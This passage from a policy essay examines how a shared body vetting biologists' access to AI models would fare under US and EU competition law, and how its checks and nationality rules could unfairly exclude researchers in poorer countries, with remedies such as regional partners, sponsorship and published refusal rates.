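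That debate is mostly about slowing the development or release of models, which restricts what firms produce. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, says AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the existing statutory protection for joint research, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, only partly covers such plans. A common vetting body should be easier to defend, because each firm could still release any model whenever it liked. The firms would do well not to discuss release dates at meetings about researchers' passports.

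A vetting body's best available step is probably to request a business review letter from the Justice Department. Its founders would describe the plan, including who votes, what data the operator shares and what happens after a refusal, and the department would say whether it currently intended to sue. The letter would cover only the plan as described and would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Private lawsuits are a real danger. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new case in which leading AI developers are accused of coordinating to slow progress.

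A state licence would not necessarily protect the body from antitrust law either. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could not claim the state's antitrust immunity, because active competitors controlled it and the state did not supervise its actions. AI firms that controlled a California-licensed operator would face the same objection unless state officials reviewed its decisions.

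### The EU's four conditions

European law is clearer about standards. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and in 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on how this applies to cooperation between competitors. A standard-setting agreement will normally be lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. Any competitor in the markets affected can take part in setting the standard.
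2. The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with it.
4. Anyone who wants to use it has access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The third condition, that compliance be voluntary, causes the most difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each choose to follow a common standard, but if they agreed with each other to refuse unapproved biologists, compliance would no longer be voluntary. The fourth condition probably means that a small French AI company should be able to use the standard for a reasonable fee, even if its larger American competitors paid to develop it.

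An agreement that fails a condition is not automatically illegal. The Commission would examine its actual effect on competition, and the firms could argue that its benefits outweighed the harm and that consumers received a fair share of those benefits. The firms would have to prove this. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission has also long warned that giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance with a standard may restrict competition, but it accepts that exclusivity can be justified for a time, for instance to recover high start-up costs. A sole operator could therefore have an exclusive contract for the first few years, after which others could seek accreditation.

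### Safeguards

No single safeguard deals with both laxity and excessive strictness, or with both capture and competition law.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Large firms lock a rival out | Members can still write rules that only they can afford |
| Published criteria | Reviewers favour a firm's customers or reject its competitors | Outsiders cannot see how reviewers judge confidential files |
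| Capped votes and funding | One or two firms dictate the standard | Firms keep the influence that comes from data and expertise |
| Researcher seats | Checks become needlessly slow or strict | Researchers may also want checks that are too lax |
| Independent appeals | A biased or mistaken refusal stands | Few applicants complain about a check that was too easy |
| No exchange of prices or customer lists | Cooperation on vetting turns into a cartel | The operator still holds sensitive information |
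| Each firm decides alone | A refusal becomes a joint boycott | An attacker can try a less careful firm |

A cap on each firm's funding has to leave the operator with enough money. In the earlier example, the two largest firms paid 30% and 25% of the $3 million fixed costs. If no firm could pay more than 25%, the operator would need $150,000 a year from a foundation or a government. A 20% cap would raise that to $450,000. The lower cap would make the operator more independent only if the new money is at least as reliable as the firms' money.

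A cap on votes should treat closely linked companies as one voter. If the threshold were a 20% ownership stake, Microsoft and OpenAI would count as one. New members of the standard-setter should also have to wait some time before they can vote, a rule that would have blocked the steel companies' recruits.

Researchers need votes, since GIFCT's advisers can only advise. They will usually resist paperwork, so they would help stop firms from burdening smaller competitors but do little to stop firms from loosening checks to win customers. Biosecurity specialists with no income from AI companies should vote too. If firms, researchers and specialists each held a third of the votes and a change to the standard needed two-thirds, no group could change it alone, but any two could, so firms could still loosen the checks with the researchers' support. The standard-setter could prevent this for high-risk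 capabilities by requiring some specialists to agree before it relaxed a check.

Appeals should be open to AI companies as well as scientists. A small developer whose model receives a high risk rating should be able to see the reasons and challenge them before people who do not work for a competitor. Nobody on loan from an AI firm should decide individual applications or write official interpretations. These experts can explain a model to the reviewers and leave before the reviewers decide, which reduces the risk of the kind of abuse that made the engineers' society liable in *Hydrolevel*.

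If firms pay a fee for each application, a firm that sees its rivals' bills can work out how many biologists each one is attracting. An outside accountant should therefore calculate the charges, send each firm only its own bill, and collect the revenue figures needed to set dues.

Letting each firm decide alone is the hardest safeguard to combine with a common vetting body. The operator can report that it refused an applicant because her employer had never heard of her, and each firm can then decide whether to give her access. If the firms all refuse her for the same good reason, that is lawful as long as they have not agreed to do so. The shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues propose should likewise give firms a warning with the evidence attached, without committing them to ban everyone on it.

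Firms that wanted a binding ban would do better to ask the legislature for one. A law could forbid all AI companies from giving the most dangerous capabilities to anyone whom the operator had refused and whose appeal had failed. Each firm would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

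## How the choice of operator affects researchers in poorer countries

Suppose two honest virologists, one in Boston and one in Bamako, apply to a common vetting body with equally good projects. The one in Bamako is more likely to be refused, because reviewers can most easily check the kinds of evidence that rich institutions routinely produce. Every operator would face this problem, but some would also impose nationality rules, while others would be better able to reduce it.

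### How an honest applicant fails the check

Carter and Butchello warn of a bias towards rich, established institutions, which particularly disadvantages scientists in poorer countries. For example, scientists can apply from an institutional email address only if their employer runs a mail service and keeps its accounts up to date. Those without one will apply from a personal address, which an impostor might also use.

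Counting an applicant's recent papers raises a similar problem, because the count partly reflects how fast her supplies arrive. Africa has 15% of the world's people but contributes 2% of its research output, according to *Strengthening Biomedical Research and Healthcare in Africa Through Localized Reagent Production*. Much of the gap probably reflects how few scientists there are, but those who work there also face harder conditions. Malaria researchers in Mali write in *Tackling malaria transmission at a single cell level in an endemic setting* that reagents take at least three to four months to arrive, often through local distributors who charge far more than the manufacturer. Saha, Saha and Saha (2018), in *Barriers in Bangladesh*, describe paywalls, customs rules and a lack of local suppliers, and recall a device for testing children's blood that got stuck in customs.

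Employers can look suspicious simply because reviewers don't know them. A co-author of a recent paper on African biosecurity works for Botswana's Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Weapons Management Authority, which is apparently an arms-control regulator, but a keyword filter might well flag its name.

DNA companies often require a biosafety officer's signature for dangerous sequences, which excludes anyone whose institution has no such officer. The gene synthesis consortium, the IGSC, advises looking for customers who seem knowledgeable and consistent, which could count against a good scientist on a phone call in her third language. Even a modest fee can be an obstacle if she has to pay it in dollars from her own pocket.

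Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria so legitimate users in these circumstances could qualify. One wanted a person to weigh the evidence, and another participant in the project stressed free or low-cost access for every legitimate user. But Carter and Butchello also want platforms to apply their criteria consistently, and flexible judgement makes that harder. A reviewer with discretion could excuse a missing email address for a scientist in Dhaka, but might also favour scientists who resemble his colleagues. The standard-setter could limit such bias by listing acceptable substitutes for each kind of evidence in advance.

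### What human review leaves behind

In an invented example, 1,000 honest applicants come from well-known institutions and 1,000 from little-known ones. In the first group, 95% have an institutional email address, compared with 60% in the second. An automatic rule rejects everyone without one, and human reviewers then reverse 80% of these rejections.

| | Well-known institutions | Little-known institutions |
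|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused by the automatic rule | 50 | 400 |
| Rescued by human review | 40 | 320 |
| Still refused | 10 | 80 |

Human review cuts the number of wrongful refusals from 450 to 90, but applicants from little-known institutions are still eight times as likely to be wrongly refused. Any remedy that reverses the same share of wrongful refusals in both groups will leave that ratio unchanged. To bring applicants from little-known institutions down to 10 wrongful refusals, the same number as the other group, reviewers would have to reverse 390 of the original 400, or 97.5%.

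Reviewers may well reverse fewer than 80% of the second group's rejections, because these are the institutions they know least about. If they reversed only half, 200 applicants would remain rejected, 20 times as many as in the first group. Even applicants who succeed have to wait for the review. At the 80% rate, that is 320 people in the second group and 40 in the first. At the three hours per application assumed earlier, the 450 reviews would take up most of one reviewer's year.

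Changing the first rule takes less work. Suppose the body also accepts a funder's confirmation or an entry in a national register of research institutes, and that this covers 25 of the 50 and 300 of the 400. Reviewers then read 125 applications instead of 450. If they approve 80% of the honest applicants, as before, 5 and 20 are still refused, so the gap falls from eightfold to fourfold.

This change should weaken security only slightly if staff confirm the new evidence at its source. An email address is already weak evidence, since an impostor can register a plausible domain name in minutes and a malicious insider has a genuine address.

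These figures are invented because there appears to be no published study of how often DNA companies refuse or delay customers in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Acelas and colleagues found that AI models' errors varied by country, but their sample was too small to settle the question. Research on poorer countries has concentrated on the sellers. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, and that many providers in poorer countries have no explicit mandate to screen. An honest scientist refused by a company that screens may therefore buy from one that doesn't. If she is refused access to an AI model, she might use an open model that nobody monitors, or ask a colleague abroad to submit her questions under his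 own name. A wrongful refusal can thus weaken security as well as harm her work.

### National agencies and nationality rules

A national agency may exclude a scientist because of where she works, however good her evidence is. With two days' notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled-access data starting 4 April 2025. The ban also ended existing projects, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. It covers data on subjects from Alzheimer's disease to adolescent brain development, and a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily.

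NIH imposed the ban to carry out a presidential order meant to keep Americans' personal data from hostile governments. It made no judgement about individual researchers, so the ban is not evidence that vetting had failed. The ban is also not mainly a rule about poor countries. It covers Cuba but no country in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, so a virologist in Mali or Bangladesh could still apply.

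However, agencies tend to reuse such lists. Since 24 October 2025, a second NIH policy has largely prohibited sending the same six countries human samples collected from Americans in NIH-supported work, according to the University of Minnesota's *Human Biospecimen Exports*. An American agency that ran a common vetting body would probably face pressure to use the list too.

Another NIH rule could affect many more poor countries if a vetting body copied it. NIH (2025) ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, in the listed countries and in any other foreign country "where there is not adequate oversight". That condition is reasonable for experiments that could start an epidemic, but applying it to the use of an AI model would punish scientists for their governments' weaknesses. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine acknowledges in *Building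 a safer Africa starts with biosafety and biosecurity* that international evaluations consistently find African states' capacities in this field below standard.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) vets individual foreign researchers and students, who need its certificate before they can get a visa to work on subjects that could help someone build advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that applying is free and that citizens of most of Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are exempt. No country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America is on the exempt list.

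ATAS approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused 1,343, or 4.5% of the total. It refused 4.0% of students and 7.3% of researchers. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those refused were dangerous, or whether applicants from poor countries were refused more often than those from rich countries that aren't exempt. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, the government says it publishes no decisions by country because the scheme is "country-agnostic", even though it exempts people by nationality.

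Delays affect more people than are counted in the official figures. In a January 2026 debate, the minister Seema Malhotra said that ATAS received about 35,000 applications the previous year, twice as many as in 2017, and processed about 98% within its standard of 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The other 2% would be about 700 people. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for St Andrews, had dealt with delays of up to six months, and said that a tenth of her local university's ATAS students had their start dates affected. *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (Times Higher Education, 2022) had already described delays of up to six months. Both sets of figures may be right, because a student who applies late can miss the start of term even if the check takes only six weeks.

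Chamberlain's main complaint was that nobody could find out what was happening. One of her constituents, a Syrian academic, was renewing his visa when his father died. If he had left for the funeral, he would have had to start his visa and ATAS applications again. All enquiries went to one email address, and when her staff rang the Foreign Office, which runs the scheme, they were told that it didn't know what ATAS was. Once officials expedited the check, it took about 14 days, but he had already missed the funeral. A researcher applying from Damascus to a vetting body in London would have no MP to pursue the case.

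### Consortia, nonprofits and international bodies

An industry consortium would have no nationality rules beyond those its members must obey, but it would tend to design its checks for the countries where its members sell most. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which launched only in the United States, is an early sign of this. A consortium can also disadvantage people without noticing. The IGSC sensibly requires resellers of regulated pathogen DNA to identify their end users. This doesn't affect a scientist in Boston who buys directly, but in Mali, where purchases often go through local distributors, a scientist's access would depend on her distributor's paperwork. Someone from such a country with a vote on the consortium's rules would probably have spotted the problem.

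A nonprofit can choose where to look for expertise. Its staff might learn something from one phone call to a colleague in Dakar that they could not learn from an institute's website. But they will know some networks better than others, and funders influence which ones. If a malaria charity pays for the outreach, malaria researchers will find the process easier than plant scientists do. An international vaccine collaboration, one of Carter and Butchello's case studies, expects users from all over the world and is still working out how to vet them.

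Even if the operator were based in Geneva, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have to obey US sanctions, so they might have to reject a researcher it had approved. The operator should tell applicants this before they send their documents. It should also record the company's decision separately from its own, so that nobody mistakes a rejection required by sanctions for a finding that the researcher is untrustworthy.

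An international body would have the strongest claim to treat countries fairly. African governments proposed universal registration in the WHO talks on pathogen data, which suggests they do not object to identity checks when they help write the rules. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at African institutions, likewise calls for African representatives to take part in setting standards. But an international body with too few reviewers would probably fall back on quick automatic rules, which would do the most harm to the scientists it was meant to help.

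### Remedies and their security costs

Regional partners could supply local knowledge to any of these operators. Masisi and colleagues review several possible partners and find that three of them, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Society for Laboratory Medicine and the African Biosafety Network, concentrate on physical laboratories and pay little attention to biological design by computer. That would be a serious weakness in a body that graded AI models, but it matters less for vetting researchers, because people who inspect laboratories are well qualified to say whether one exists, who works there and what it is equipped to do. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine reports that three regional centres of excellence in biosafety and biosecurity have opened.

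The security risk depends on how much power the partners have. If they could approve researchers themselves, an impostor refused by the operator could try again with a partner. Mutual recognition has the same weakness. If the partners only gather evidence and the operator makes every decision, an impostor still has to deceive the operator. A local official might take a bribe or give in to pressure from his government, so the operator should include the partners in its covert tests.

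Sponsorship by a known institution is quicker to set up. The malaria team in Mali sends samples to the Sanger Institute in Britain for sequencing, and Sanger could presumably vouch for scientists it has worked with. Carter and Butchello think that membership of a research collaboration, like the shared funding mentioned earlier, could count as evidence even for high-risk tools. Sponsorship adds little security risk if the sponsor knows the applicant well and could lose its own access for vouching carelessly.

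Sponsorship makes scientists in poorer countries dependent on richer partners. A sponsor might expect to be named as an author, or delay an application from a competing group. The disputes at GISAID show how easily arguments over scientific credit become mixed up with arguments over access. Sponsorship should therefore be one of several ways to prove legitimacy, and the sponsor should not see an unpublished research plan unless the applicant agrees.

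Supervised access through a hosted interface may be the most useful remedy, because the firm that runs the model can watch how it is used by an applicant the operator is unsure about. While the operator confirms the applicant's employer, firms could let her use less dangerous features immediately, with a limit on the number of queries. She should have to wait for the most dangerous capabilities, because a query limit is not enough protection when an attacker may need only a few good answers.

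*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that university laboratories may not adopt managed access, because maintaining a hosted service costs money and promotion committees reward open software instead. This is a good objection for specialised biological tools, many of which come from universities, but it applies less to OpenAI or Anthropic, which host their models anyway. A more lasting concern, which Masisi and colleagues raise about African research generally, is dependence on foreign digital infrastructure. A host can cut off a misuser in seconds, but also a whole country at two days' notice, as NIH did. Contracts could at least promise researchers time to retrieve their work unless the host had evidence of danger.

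Fee waivers are easier to justify. In the earlier example where applicants covered all the costs, each paid about $47. If a quarter of them paid nothing, the others would pay about $63. The fee would not stop a serious impostor, so waiving it barely reduces security.

Applicants with unusual evidence are helped by a right of appeal and by being told why they were refused, because they can't supply what is missing until they know what it is. Impostors can learn from these reasons too, but the operator can limit this by naming the fact it could not confirm and keeping its methods for detecting forgeries secret. "We could not confirm that your institute employs you" is enough for an honest scientist to act on. Applicants should be able to appeal in writing, for free, in a language they know well.

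Finally, the operator should publish its refusal rates by country. Britain has resisted doing even part of this. In ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), Britain's information regulator ruled that the government could withhold a breakdown of refused ATAS student applications on national security grounds, and the Information Tribunal dismissed an appeal. Detailed figures might show a hostile state which of its applicants tend to get through, but broad annual figures would give away much less.

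Refusal rates are imprecise for countries with few applicants. If the operator refuses 3 of 20 applicants from Mali, the rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Readers of the published figures could also work out who the three were. The operator should therefore combine data from several years or neighbouring countries until the groups are large enough to avoid both problems.

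Even a reliable refusal rate cannot show whether the refusals were mistaken, because applicants from different countries may differ in other ways. The independent tester could measure this by submitting its honest applications in matched pairs, with the same project and qualifications but different employers and countries. If reviewers approved 95 of 100 applicants who appeared to work in Boston and 80 of 100 otherwise identical ones who appeared to work in Bamako, the operator would know that it was wrongly refusing honest scientists because of where they worked. It could then read the 20 refused files to find out which check was responsible.
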